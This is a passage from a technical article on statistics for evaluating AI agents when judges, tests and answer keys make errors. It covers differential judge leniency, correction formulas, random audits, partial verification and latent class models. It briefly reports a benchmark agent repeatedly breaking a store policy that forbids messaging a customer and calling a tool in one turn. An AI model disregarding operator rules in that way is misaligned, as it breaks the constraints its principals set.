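| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 / 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 / 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 |

Gemma is slightly better in both subjects, but all eight raw and corrected estimates put it behind, with 95% intervals entirely below zero. Giving each model its own labels helped, but not always enough. For biology with the Mistral judge, prediction-powered inference then got the direction right but put the gap at 14.9 points, about three times its true size. The Rogan–Gladen formula with separate labels gave an interval from −64 to +53, too wide to show which model is better.

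Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. A clear difference is a good warning sign, as it was in biology, but in maths the difference was too small to distinguish from zero and the shared correction still failed. Equal values of J don't guarantee equal error rates. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 for one agent, and 0.7 and 0.9 for another. J is 0.6 for both, but if both agents succeed half the time, the judge passes 60% of the first agent's runs and 40% of the second's. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is therefore safer.

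### Twenty upgrades of a coding agent

Li measured how large differential error is for successive versions of real agents. The study uses patches for the same 250 issues from 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, all made with a simple program called mini-SWE-agent. Three judge models (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol) read each issue and patch but could not run the code. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, became unavailable before finishing. The benchmark's tests were the reference. Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions, mostly model upgrades such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, before collecting any of the judges' verdicts on these patches.

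The judges passed many patches that failed the tests. For the median agent, Gemini and GPT-5 mini passed about 66% of failed patches, and GPT-6 Sol passed 40%. The rates varied widely between agents, from 7.5% to 95% for Gemini, and were higher for stronger agents. On the same issues, the judges passed failed patches from the stronger half of agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Stronger agents' wrong patches may look more like correct ones, but the study doesn't establish the cause. To test whether agents were persuading the judges, Li randomly added the agent's closing message to what the judge saw, and this made no measurable difference.

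This leniency makes upgrades look better than they are. On average, attenuation took about four points off the new version's gain, but differential error added nearly seven, so the judged gain was 2.8 points too large. Because the two partly offset each other, the raw comparisons had an average absolute error of only 3.8 points. Correcting each new version with the old version's error rates removed the attenuation but magnified the differential error, since the judges' median J was only 0.19 to 0.38. The average absolute error rose to 19.5 points, and 59 of the 60 comparisons (20 pairs, each graded by three judges) got worse.

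Dividing by a small J also magnifies sampling noise, so the correction could make results somewhat worse even if the agents' error rates were equal. To measure this effect, Li simulated judges without agent-specific errors by shuffling the real verdicts between agents, keeping the task and the true outcome fixed. Li also repeated the main comparison on AgentRewardBench and τ-bench. All columns in the table except the last use real verdicts.

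| Benchmark | Average error, raw (points) | Average error, corrected (points) | Ratio | Ratio with simulated judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.8 | 19.5 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| AgentRewardBench | 4.3 | 6.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| τ-bench, airline | about 7 | 28 | 4.0 | not simulated |
| τ-bench, retail | about 11 | 46 | 4.1 | not simulated |

How much the correction increases error depends heavily on the judge. It raised Claude Opus 5.5's average error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points on the patches that model did grade.

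The tests are also an imperfect reference, as the audits of SWE-bench Verified showed. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review a sample of patches alongside the maintainers' own fixes. It disputed the test result for 23% of the patches that had failed the tests but that most of the judges had passed, so some of the judges' "false passes" may be errors in the tests. Allowing for such errors lowered the judges' average false-pass rates by only two to four points and hardly changed the link with ability. But GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and Li's planned human review has not been done. A follow-up with eight configurations of OpenHands, a different coding agent, found the same link with ability, but it used the same 250 issues, so any faults in their tests would affect it too.

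### A nine-point gap reversed

The most striking reversal in Li's study comes from τ-bench's retail tasks. According to the benchmark's database check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 71% of attempts and GPT-4o in 62%. GPT-6 Sol, a judge that read the store's policy and the whole conversation, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead, with a 95% interval from 11.8 to 24.1. The other three judges ranked the two agents correctly but exaggerated Claude's lead, putting it at 11 to 21 points.

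The reversal seems to come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's habit of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. The policy forbids this, and it was the rule Claude broke most often in *Willful Disobedience*. Claude broke it an average of 7.4 times per successful retail conversation, compared with 0.5 times for GPT-4o. The database check ignores the rule. Across both sets of tasks, GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and mentioned the rule in about 32% of its explanations. It rejected 236 of GPT-4o's and never mentioned the rule. Without the rejections that mention it, Claude would have about 239, close to GPT-4o's 236. The habit could therefore account for the entire difference in sensitivity if the judge would otherwise have passed those conversations.

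Whether the judge, GPT-6 Sol, was wrong depends on the target condition. The judge has a large differential error if success means reaching the right database state. If success means following the policy, the database check has a large differential error instead, because it passes far more of Claude's violations than of GPT-4o's. Nobody could have learned this from labels on GPT-4o's conversations alone, because the rule had no visible effect on the judge's grades for them.

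### When agent and reference make the same mistakes

An agent can look better than it is if it makes the same errors as the reference answers, as when a monitor misses the same unsafe runs as the human labellers. Phelps and Hutson (1995), in *Estimating diagnostic test accuracy using a "fuzzy gold standard"*, used computer simulations of medical tests to show that shared errors can make measured accuracy too high.

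Suppose a model writes the reference answers for 100 tasks and gets 20 of them wrong. An agent really solves 70 of the tasks. On the 20 with a wrong reference, it repeats the reference's mistake 10 times, is right 4 times and makes some other mistake 6 times. Its score is 76, made up of the 66 correct answers that the reference accepts and the 10 repeated mistakes. In general,

measured score − true score = repeated mistakes − correct answers that the reference rejects.

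A perfect agent would score 80 on this benchmark, while an exact copy of the model that wrote the reference would score 100.

Different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more mistakes in common, even if they came from different companies. The researchers then used one model's answers as the reference for the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the reference model, especially ones from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger models. Model-written reference answers are therefore least suitable for evaluating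 agents that are more accurate than the model that wrote them.

A human-written reference can have the same problem if agents have learned its peculiarities in training. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrected the labels of a set of difficult photographs. With the new labels, the best of 103 models gained credit for 26% of the answers previously marked wrong, but lost it for 13% of those previously marked right, where it had matched a label for something that wasn't in the picture. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. Similarly, GPT-5.2 knew about the unstated `edit_only` parameter in SWE-bench Verified.

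The evidence is mixed on whether a judge favours its own family of models when it only reads an agent's run instead of answering the question itself. In AgentRewardBench, Li found that a Claude judge passed Claude's failed runs 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, while a Llama judge passed Llama's failures 7.9 points less often. These are two of three nominally significant results among 14 comparisons, so chance may explain some of them. Choosing a judge from another company may help, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors.

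### Do rankings survive?

Many people use a benchmark only to find out which agent is better, and grading errors affect rankings less than scores. Li's three judges ranked the 35 coding submissions much as the tests did, with Kendall correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 (1 means an identical order), so roughly 10–15% of pairs were in the wrong order, ignoring ties. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the rankings before and after the labels were corrected had a correlation of 0.90, which means about 5% of pairs switched order. On AgentRewardBench, the judged order of two agents was wrong in only four of 90 comparisons.

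Differential error causes some of this stability. A judge that is more lenient towards strong agents' failures widens their lead over weak agents, so the order stays right even though the scores are wrong. Longer runs, or a habit that only one judge penalizes, can narrow or reverse this gap, as B's scores and the τ-bench reversal show.

A high rank correlation is also weak evidence that close pairs are ordered correctly, because most pairs on a leaderboard are far apart and easy to order. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compares two image models using corrected labels and reports that the smaller one, ResNet-18, overtakes the larger ResNet-50 when the share of mislabelled images in the test set rises from about 3% to just 9%. Among agents, GPT-4o mini judges rank GPT-4o above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AgentRewardBench, while the experts put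 Claude ahead by 1.7 points, a gap too small to mean much. The benchmark's rule-based grader ranks Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, which is more worrying because the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead.

Even a perfect grader couldn't settle many close comparisons. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) takes the test results as given and examines all 45 pairs among the top ten submissions to SWE-bench Verified. In 39 of them, the difference was either under two points or too uncertain to show which submission was better. *GAUGE* (2026), which compares model judges with verifiable rewards for 25 customer-service agents, likewise attributes the judges' trouble with near-equal agents to the small differences between those agents and the limited precision of the rewards.

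When two agents perform similarly, the practical danger is false confidence that one is better. In eight of Li's 60 comparisons, the judge's scores showed a significant improvement where the tests could not establish one. No judge's scores showed a significant decline where there was a real improvement, and the total number of disagreements was no higher than for simulated judges without agent-specific errors. But one change to a Claude Sonnet 4.5 configuration lowered the test pass rate by 0.4 points, while two judges' scores showed significant gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

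How large a lead has to be depends on how far the error rates could differ. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* proves that if neither the sensitivity nor the false-pass rate differs between two agents by more than η, then, apart from sampling error,

(judged gap − η) ÷ J ≤ true gap ≤ (judged gap + η) ÷ J.

With J at 0.85 and η at three points, a judged lead of five points means a true lead of between two and nine points. An agent with a judged lead of two points could actually be anywhere from one point behind to six points ahead. Estimating η requires labelled runs of both agents, because whether the grader has the same error rates on both can't be determined from their scores alone.

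## Why rechecking only the failures misleads

Expert labels are expensive, so auditors tend to use them on runs the grader marked as failures. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs and actually succeeds in 700, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Really succeeded | Really failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 630 | 30 | 660 |
| Grader fails | 70 | 270 | 340 |

The raw score is 66%, four points too low. Experts recheck all 340 failing verdicts and change the 70 false fails to passes, which raises the score to 73%. That is three points too high, because the 30 false passes still count as successes. The experts would also have to recheck the 660 passes to get the true score of 70%.

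The recheck fixed 70 of the grader's 100 mistakes but brought the score only one point closer to the truth, because the false fails it corrected had been partly cancelling out the false passes. Rechecking only the failures makes the score worse whenever there are fewer than twice as many false fails as false passes. If the agent really succeeded in half of its runs, this grader would make 50 mistakes of each kind, and the raw score would be correct at 50%. Rechecking the failures would raise it to 55%.

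The error that remains after rechecking only the failures is (1 − specificity) × (1 − true success rate), so weak agents benefit most. At 90% specificity, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time scores 28%.

Rechecking only some agents' failures is even worse. If two agents both actually succeed in 70% of their runs and experts recheck only one agent's failures, that agent scores 73% and the other 66%. *The Shared Word* (2026), a benchmark of Dutch puzzles in which one word must fit three clues, ran into this problem. Its annotators first reviewed every answer marked wrong from a few models and one person. They found some valid alternatives and realized that reviewing only these participants' answers was unfair to everyone else. The full set had 18,866 different answers marked wrong, too many to review, so they checked those that occurred at least six times and rescored everyone with the same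 expanded answer key. A correct answer that only one model gave may still count as wrong.

### Discrepant analysis

Medical researchers have used a similar shortcut, called *discrepant analysis*, to evaluate new tests. They give everyone the new test and an imperfect reference test. They accept the result when the two agree, and when they disagree, they run a third test, the resolver, and accept its result. An audit works the same way if it rechecks a benchmark's answer key only where a model disagrees with it. The model is the new test, the answer key is the reference test, and the auditor is the resolver.

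The resolver never sees cases where the new test and the reference make the same mistake. These cases count as correct for both, so the new test helps define the truth it is measured against. Subtil and colleagues list several critics who argue that this biases the method, usually in the new test's favour. One of them, Hadgu, wrote about DNA tests for chlamydia in 1997 and called the method "inappropriate and unscientific" in 2000. The US Food and Drug Administration also considers it inappropriate for estimating sensitivity and specificity. Schachter's 2001 defence of the method is a rare exception.

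Subtil and colleagues' own calculations are kinder to it. In their main example, 10% of people have the disease and the new test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The reference and the resolver each detect 60% of the sick and clear 95% of the healthy. Their formulas give these results for the new test:

| Compared with | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The reference alone | 56% | 86% |
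| Both other tests, counting a person as sick only if both are positive | 85% | 85% |
| Discrepant analysis | 94% | 89% |

Discrepant analysis comes closest to the true 90% on both measures. But it overstates sensitivity, and Subtil and colleagues consider an overestimate more serious than an underestimate in medicine. An overestimate is also more serious in a benchmark that helps a company decide whether an agent is ready for customers. The example also assumes that the three tests make mistakes independently. The overestimate grows if the new test and the reference tend to make the same mistakes, as models often do.

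Some modified versions also send a sample of the agreeing cases to the resolver. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether this removes enough of the bias.

### Partial verification

*Partial verification bias* can arise in medicine when only some patients receive a trustworthy follow-up test. For example, doctors may take biopsies mainly from people whose first test was positive. The comparison then includes few of the people the first test missed, so that test's measured sensitivity is too high. An audit that concentrates on failures has the same problem in reverse, because it rechecks few of the passes.

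Suppose the grader's true sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and experts check all 340 failing verdicts from the 1,000 runs but only a random 66 of the 660 passes. Among those 66 passes, they find 63 real successes and 3 real failures. If they pool all 406 labels, the grader appears to have passed only 63 of 133 successful runs, a sensitivity of 47%, and failed 270 of 273 unsuccessful runs, a specificity of 99%.

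Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It works as follows:

1. Within each verdict, find the share of checked runs that succeeded. Here it is 63/66 for passes and 70/340 for fails.
2. Multiply each share by the total number of runs with that verdict, which gives 630 and 70 successes.
3. Calculate the error rates from these totals. Sensitivity is 630/700 and specificity is 270/300, both 90%.

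The correction assumes that, among runs with the same verdict, the chance of being checked doesn't depend on whether the run really succeeded. If the experts had picked the 66 passes that looked most suspicious, they would have found more than three bad ones, and scaling up from that sample would have overstated the number of bad passes. If they had checked no passes, they would have had no sample from which to estimate that number.

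Umemneku Chikere and colleagues count 51 statistical methods for studies that verify only some patients. Three of these apply when the remaining patients get a weaker reference test. An agent audit has the same design if, for instance, experts read the failed runs and a model reads the passes.

### Failures concentrate the errors

*ShellBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday tasks, checked both the passes and the fails given by its model judge. Annotators graded a sample of the same individual criteria without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with 186 of 198 passes and 64 of 80 fails, so 6% of the passes and 20% of the fails were wrong.

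Whether this judge is too strict or too lenient overall depends on how often it passes decisions. At these rates, false passes and false fails balance when it passes about 77% of them. Above that, false passes outnumber false fails and the judge is too lenient overall, but someone who checked only the fails would probably still call it too strict.

Wrong answer keys are also concentrated among the failures, and more so as models improve. Suppose 30 of 1,000 keys are wrong and a model gives the right answer 95% of the time. It will fail about 49 questions with correct keys and nearly all of the 30 with wrong keys, which therefore account for almost 40% of its failures. With the same keys and a model that is right 99% of the time, that share rises to about 75%.

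Real audits of failures find shares of this size. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) examined 100 failures by a model that answers questions about images and found 45 real errors and 37 wrong labels. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that benchmark faults caused between 0% and 93% of the apparent errors, depending on the benchmark. Neither result shows what share of all labels is wrong.

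*Hard or Mislabeled?* measured how often answers were disputed in VQA v2, a large set of questions about images. It counted an answer as disputed if at most three of ten annotators had given it. Answers were disputed for 13% of all questions, compared with 53% of the questions that every model failed.

No fixed ratio converts a figure for failures into one for the whole benchmark. The researchers expected AdVQA, whose questions had fooled earlier models, to have more disputed answers than VQA v2, but it had fewer. Scaling OpenAI's 59.4% for tasks that o3 didn't reliably solve, or Dong and colleagues' 15.3% for failed runs, to a whole benchmark therefore requires checking some of the other tasks or runs.

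### Sixty-three wrong keys in MMLU

On 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released an audit of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic subjects. They gave 5,406 of its questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and selected only the 69 questions on which all 12 models chose the same answer and it differed from the key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes the results.

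The key was wrong in 63 of the 69 cases, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of those 63. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a third option for the other. One question asked what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both fall, but the models' shared answer was that net exports fall and GDP stays the same.

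Unanimous disagreement is a good way to find wrong keys, since at least 91% of the flagged keys were wrong. The 63 wrong keys found this way affect only 1.2% of the questions tested, but the true share may be higher because nobody rechecked the other keys in the same way.

MMLU-Redux, the corrected dataset in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), allows a rough estimate of how many errors the method missed. Its annotators reviewed 5,700 questions across all 57 subjects, whether or not models disagreed with the key. Yue and Vance's comparison included 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected. All 12 models disagreed with only 34 of them, so the method would have missed the other 51, or 60%. Adding the 29 errors that Yue and Vance newly identified brings the known total to 114, or 2.1% of the questions.

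If the method also finds 40% of the undiscovered wrong keys, the total is about 63 ÷ 0.40, or 158 (2.9%). That total is probably too low if the errors both projects missed are subtle. *Are We Done with MMLU?* estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, but its definition of an error also covers faults such as missing context.

Correcting the 63 keys adds the same 61 points, or 1.1 percentage points, to each of the 12 models, so the differences between them stay the same. Only keys on which the models disagree can change the ranking, and a search for unanimous answers leaves all of these out.

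*From Small to Large* (2026) makes this point about medical benchmarks. Its auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, flagged possible errors in the answer keys for 65 of the 107 questions that all 12 models missed, and for 60 of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed. Removing all 125 questions left the ranking unchanged. Corrections mattered more on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second on that benchmark after researchers revised the flawed questions.

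Agreement between models also can't replace the expert check. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight candidate answers to each medical question with the official answer key. When all eight agreed, they were wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three benchmarks and 79% of the time on the harder MedXpertQA. Some answers marked wrong may be right, but faulty keys seem unlikely to explain most of the 79%.

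### What a one-sided audit can establish

An audit like Yue and Vance's gives benchmark maintainers a list of faults to fix, and each confirmed fault raises the known minimum number of errors. If the auditors drew the failures at random, the audit also estimates the share of failing verdicts that are wrong.

Rechecking only the failures also limits the true success rate, although not very tightly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds that assume nothing about unchecked answers. Once experts have rechecked every failure in the 1,000 runs, these bounds put the true success rate between 7% (if every pass is false) and 73% (if none is). The 73% is therefore a ceiling, not an estimate. If other evidence shows that at most one pass in ten is false, the range narrows to between 66.4% and 73%.

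### Random audits of passes and failures

Auditors can avoid these problems by giving every run a known chance of being checked. The chances don't have to be equal, but none can be zero. The simplest way to use the labels is *inverse-probability weighting*:

1. Fix the chances before looking at any labels, for example 10% for passes and 20% for fails.
2. Draw the runs at random and have experts label them without seeing the verdicts.
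3. Divide each label by the run's chance of selection, so that a checked pass counts for ten runs and a checked fail for five.
4. Add up the weighted successes and divide by the total number of runs.

In the 1,000-run example, the experts would check 66 passes and 68 fails and find, on average, 63 successes among the passes and 14 among the fails. The weighted total is 63 × 10 + 14 × 5 = 700 successes, or 70%. Without the weights, the estimated success rate would be 77/134, or 57%, because the sample contains too many failing verdicts.

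*Prediction-powered inference* instead uses a random sample of all the runs. It subtracts the grader's pass rate on that sample from the experts' and adds the difference to the grader's overall score. A typical sample of 100 runs would contain three false passes and seven false fails, so the difference would be four points and the estimate 66 + 4 = 70%. If the sample contained only runs the grader had failed, the difference would be about 21 points and the estimate 87%.

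PPI++, the tuned version in Chen and colleagues' paper, starts from the experts' success rate in the sample. It then adds λ times the grader's pass rate on the other runs minus its pass rate on the sample. With λ at 0 it ignores the grader, and with λ at 1 it is the ordinary method. The best λ depends mainly on the gap in true success rate between runs the grader passed and runs it failed. Here that gap is 95% minus 21%, or about 0.75. With 100 of the 1,000 runs labelled, the best λ is slightly lower, at 0.67.

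*Augmented inverse-probability weighting* (AIPW) combines weighting with a prediction for each run. Ameur and colleagues recommend it as the default when there is money for human labels. Let m be the predicted probability that a run succeeded, φ its chance of being checked, and Y the expert's label (1 for success and 0 for failure). R is 1 if an expert checked the run and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the average over all runs of

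m + (R ÷ φ) × (Y − m).

The steps are:

1. Choose φ for each run, draw the sample and collect the labels.
2. Split the runs into groups. Predict m for each group with a model trained on labels from the other groups, using the verdict and features such as the run's length.
3. For each checked run, divide the prediction's error by φ and add it to m. For the others, use m alone.
4. Average the results.

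Suppose m is 0.95 for every pass and φ is 0.1. An unchecked pass contributes 0.95, a checked success 0.95 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45, and a checked failure 0.95 − 0.95 × 10 = −8.55. With 594 unchecked passes, 63 checked successes and 3 checked failures, the total is 630, which is correct. If the model had predicted only 0.5 for each pass, the total would still be 630. Bad predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, as long as the auditors set each pass's chance of being checked in advance and kept to it.

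This also protects AIPW against the transport bias of borrowed error rates. In Ameur and colleagues' simulation of four agents, its bias stayed below 0.3 points for every agent. Its 95% intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time when all runs were equally likely to be selected, and 95% when uncertain runs were more likely to be selected. In the harder simulation with 48 kinds of run, estimating error rates separately for each kind gave an average error of 7.7 points, even with 4,800 labels. AIPW's average error was about two points with a random audit of 12% of the scored runs.

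### How many labels an audit needs

In the 1,000-run example, 100 labels give roughly these 95% margins of error:

| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Random sample, ignoring the grader | ±8.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±5.4 points |
| 50 passes and 50 fails, weighted | ±5.1 points |

Without the grader, matching the tuned method would take about 217 labels. The equal split in the last row is the most efficient whenever the grader's sensitivity equals its specificity.

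When there are many more runs than labels, the saving from the tuned method equals the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and the truth. That saving is 60% for this grader, but only 18% for a judge with the same sensitivity and a specificity of 48%. That judge's J is 0.38, at the top of the range of median values that Li found for judges of coding agents.

Auditors can also waste labels by dividing them badly among groups of answers. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions by how confident the model said it was, then simulated audits of 200 answers. Sampling each group in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.5 points, slightly better than the roughly 2.8 points expected from a random sample. Most answers were in a few groups, so taking the same number from each group gave an error of 4.6 points, about what 75 randomly chosen labels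 would give. The model's confidence didn't have to be accurate, since it only determined the groups.

Fine-tuning each run's chance of selection gains little. In Ameur and colleagues' simulations, giving every run the same chance resulted in a variance only 7.7% above that of the best possible allocation.

A model judge saves fewer human labels if auditors use those labels only to measure its error rates and correct the score it gives. Choi and colleagues compared this approach with a plain random audit for 56 pairs of models, one answering and one judging. Only six pairs needed fewer human labels with the judge on MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5, but using it would still have required four times as many human labels as using no judge. The tuned method avoids needing these extra labels in large samples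 because λ can fall towards zero, but the estimate of λ is unreliable when there are few labels.

Auditors also need to decide when to stop. If they recalculate an ordinary 95% interval after every run and stop when the result looks decisive, the interval will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. Ordinary intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of 200 simulated audits of up to 3,000 runs each. Ameur and colleagues' alternative, a *confidence sequence*, is valid however often auditors check. Its intervals contained the true value at every check in 99.5% of the audits, but they are wider.

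### When the auditors make mistakes

All of these methods estimate how often the auditors would judge the agent successful, so the auditors' mistakes bias the estimate just as a grader's mistakes bias a raw score. If auditors with a sensitivity and specificity of 95% check all 1,000 runs, they accept 680 instead of the correct 700. This two-point bias is small compared with the margins in the table, but more labels don't reduce it, so it becomes the main source of error in a large enough audit.

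Auditors' mistakes distort the grader's error rates much more. Among the 660 passes, these auditors would catch 28 or 29 of the 30 false passes but also reject about 32 good runs. The grader would seem to have made 60 false passes, twice the real number. When one kind of verdict is nearly always right, a large share of its apparent errors are likely to be the auditors' mistakes.

In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), the author labelled 30 parts of model answers without seeing the judge's verdicts and disagreed with the judge on 12. On a second look, five of the disagreements were the author's mistakes, three were the judge's, and four were borderline. Counting all 12 against the judge would have overstated its errors. But the second look covered only the disagreements, so it could not reveal mistakes that the author and the judge had both made.

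If the auditors' own error rates are known, the Rogan–Gladen formula can also correct the success rate they report. In the example, (0.68 − 0.05) ÷ 0.90 recovers the true 70%, but the correction increases the variance by about 23%. Measuring the auditors' error rates requires a set of runs whose true status is known, such as runs that several experts have each examined closely. Choi and colleagues note that without such a set, a single fallible label per run generally isn't enough to determine the true success rate.

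## Estimating error with no trusted reference

Several fallible verdicts on the same run can be more informative than one. The simplest approach is to combine them into a single verdict with a fixed rule, which medical researchers call a *composite reference standard*. A latent class model instead estimates each grader's error rates from how often the graders agree. It needs no trusted labels, but it relies on strong assumptions about the graders' mistakes that model judges often violate.

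### Composite rules and panels

Suppose agents A and B each make 500 runs on customer-service tasks, and 600 of the 1,000 runs actually succeed. A gold-trajectory match passes 340 runs, and a reviewer who skims each conversation passes 620. The gold match has a sensitivity of 50%, because half of the successful runs take a path that isn't in the gold trajectories, and a specificity of 90%. The reviewer has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. The gold match and the reviewer make their mistakes independently.

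Under "pass if either passes", a run fails only if both graders reject it. The sensitivity is therefore 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 95%, but the specificity drops to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% because either grader can wrongly pass a bad run. "Pass if both pass" lowers sensitivity and raises specificity.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold match alone | 50% | 90% | 0.40 | 34% |
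| Reviewer alone | 90% | 80% | 0.70 | 62% |
| Pass if either passes | 95% | 72% | 0.67 | 68% |
| Pass if both pass | 45% | 98% | 0.43 | 28% |

The two composites give success rates 40 points apart on the same runs, and neither has a higher J than the reviewer alone. If a model judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 75% is added as a third grader, a majority vote has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 91.5%. Its J of about 0.77 is higher than that of any single grader. These gains shrink if the graders tend to make the same mistakes.

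A composite reference is a poor standard for evaluating any test that is part of it. *When Diagnosis Meets Reality*, a study of malaria tests in Saudi Arabia, counts a patient as infected if either PCR, which detects the parasite's DNA, or a second test is positive. Under that rule, no positive PCR result can be counted as false, so PCR's measured specificity should be 100% regardless of its real accuracy. The study reports 75%, which is impossible under its own rule. *Evaluation of the recombinant protein Sh-TSP-2 for the serological diagnosis*, on the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, counts patients with negative microscopy as infected if at least two of the three tests under evaluation are positive. If two of those tests give a false positive for the same patient, both errors are scored as correct, much as in discrepant analysis.

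An expert panel combines several people's verdicts into a composite reference. If three experts each judge 90% of runs correctly and err independently, their majority verdict is correct about 97% of the time. But voting can't correct a mistake that all three make because of faulty instructions. Panels should record each member's vote before any discussion, because discussion leaves only one verdict per run and no disagreements to learn from.

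### Counting the unknowns

A latent class model needs those separate votes. Of the 1,000 runs, both the gold match and the reviewer pass 278, only the gold match passes 62, only the reviewer passes 342, and neither passes 318. Because the four counts must add up to 1,000, only three are independent. But the model has five unknowns: the true success rate and each grader's sensitivity and specificity.

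Very different estimates therefore fit the counts exactly. If the gold match is perfect, the agents succeed 34% of the time, and the reviewer has a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 48%. If the reviewer is perfect, the agents succeed 62% of the time, and the gold match has a sensitivity of 45%. The real values, which include a success rate of 60%, fit equally well.

More graders or more groups of runs add observations faster than unknowns.

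| Design | Observed quantities | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two graders, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Three graders, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Two graders, two populations | 6 | 6 |

The last row is the design from *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980). It has only six unknowns, four error rates and two success rates, because each grader keeps the same error rates in both populations. For R graders and S populations, the paper's condition for having enough observations is S ≥ R ÷ (2^(R−1) − 1).

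### Two graders and two agents

Agents A and B can serve as the two populations. Their runs divide as follows.

| | Both pass | Only gold match | Only reviewer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (500 runs) | 182 | 28 | 198 | 92 |
| Agent B (500 runs) | 96 | 34 | 144 | 226 |

Hui and Walter give formulas for the estimates, but a case this small can be solved by hand:

1. Compare the pass rates. The gold match passes 42% of A's runs and 26% of B's, a gap of 0.16. The reviewer passes 76% and 48%, a gap of 0.28. Each gap is J times the true gap, which we can call d, so the two values of J are 0.16/d and 0.28/d.
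2. Measure the excess agreement, meaning how much more often both graders pass a run than they would if their verdicts were unrelated. For A it is 0.364 − 0.42 × 0.76 = 0.0448, and for B it is 0.192 − 0.26 × 0.48 = 0.0672.
3. If the graders err independently, the excess agreement equals p(1 − p) times both values of J. Substituting them gives p(1 − p) = d² for A and p(1 − p) = 1.5d² for B.
4. Solve these two equations together with d = p(A) − p(B). The answer is 80% for A and 40% for B. The mirror image, 20% and 60%, also fits, but it would require both graders to pass bad runs more often than good ones.
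5. With d = 0.4, J is 0.4 for the gold match and 0.7 for the reviewer. The gold match's false-pass rate is 0.42 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 10%, and its sensitivity is 50%.

Nobody labelled a single run, yet the estimates are exactly right.

Hui and Walter's example compared two tuberculosis tests, Mantoux and Tine, in 555 people from a US school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second were infected, and that Mantoux missed 3.4% of infections and Tine 3.1%. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis a culture had confirmed, Mantoux had missed 3.0% and Tine 3.3%. These rates are reassuringly close to the estimates, although some of these patients were probably in the sanatorium data too. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but Mantoux and Tine are both skin tests.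 The comparison with culture also checks only the missed infections, not the false alarms.

The two populations must differ in their true success rates. If A and B succeeded equally often, d would be zero and the second agent would add no information. The method therefore works poorly for agents of similar ability, which are usually the ones people want to compare.

The grader's error rates must also be the same for both agents. Suppose B takes the recorded path less often than A, so the gold match's sensitivity is 30% for B and still 50% for A. B's row in the table becomes 60, 30, 180 and 230. The same steps now put A at 73% and B at 18%, when the truth is still 80% and 40%. They also put the reviewer's specificity at 61%, although the reviewer hasn't changed. The model fits the counts perfectly, because six unknowns can reproduce any six observations of this kind, so the output doesn't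 reveal the error. Since differential error is common in agent grading, using two agents as the populations is risky.

*Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, which plans a trial of a cattle tuberculosis test, recommends estimating the test's error rates separately in vaccinated and unvaccinated animals if each group can be divided into subgroups with clearly different infection rates. For agents, that would mean splitting each agent's runs by whether the task was easy or hard. But the graders would then need to have the same error rates on both kinds of task, and the judges in AgentRewardBench missed far more successes among long runs than short ones.

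### Three graders and the Dawid–Skene method

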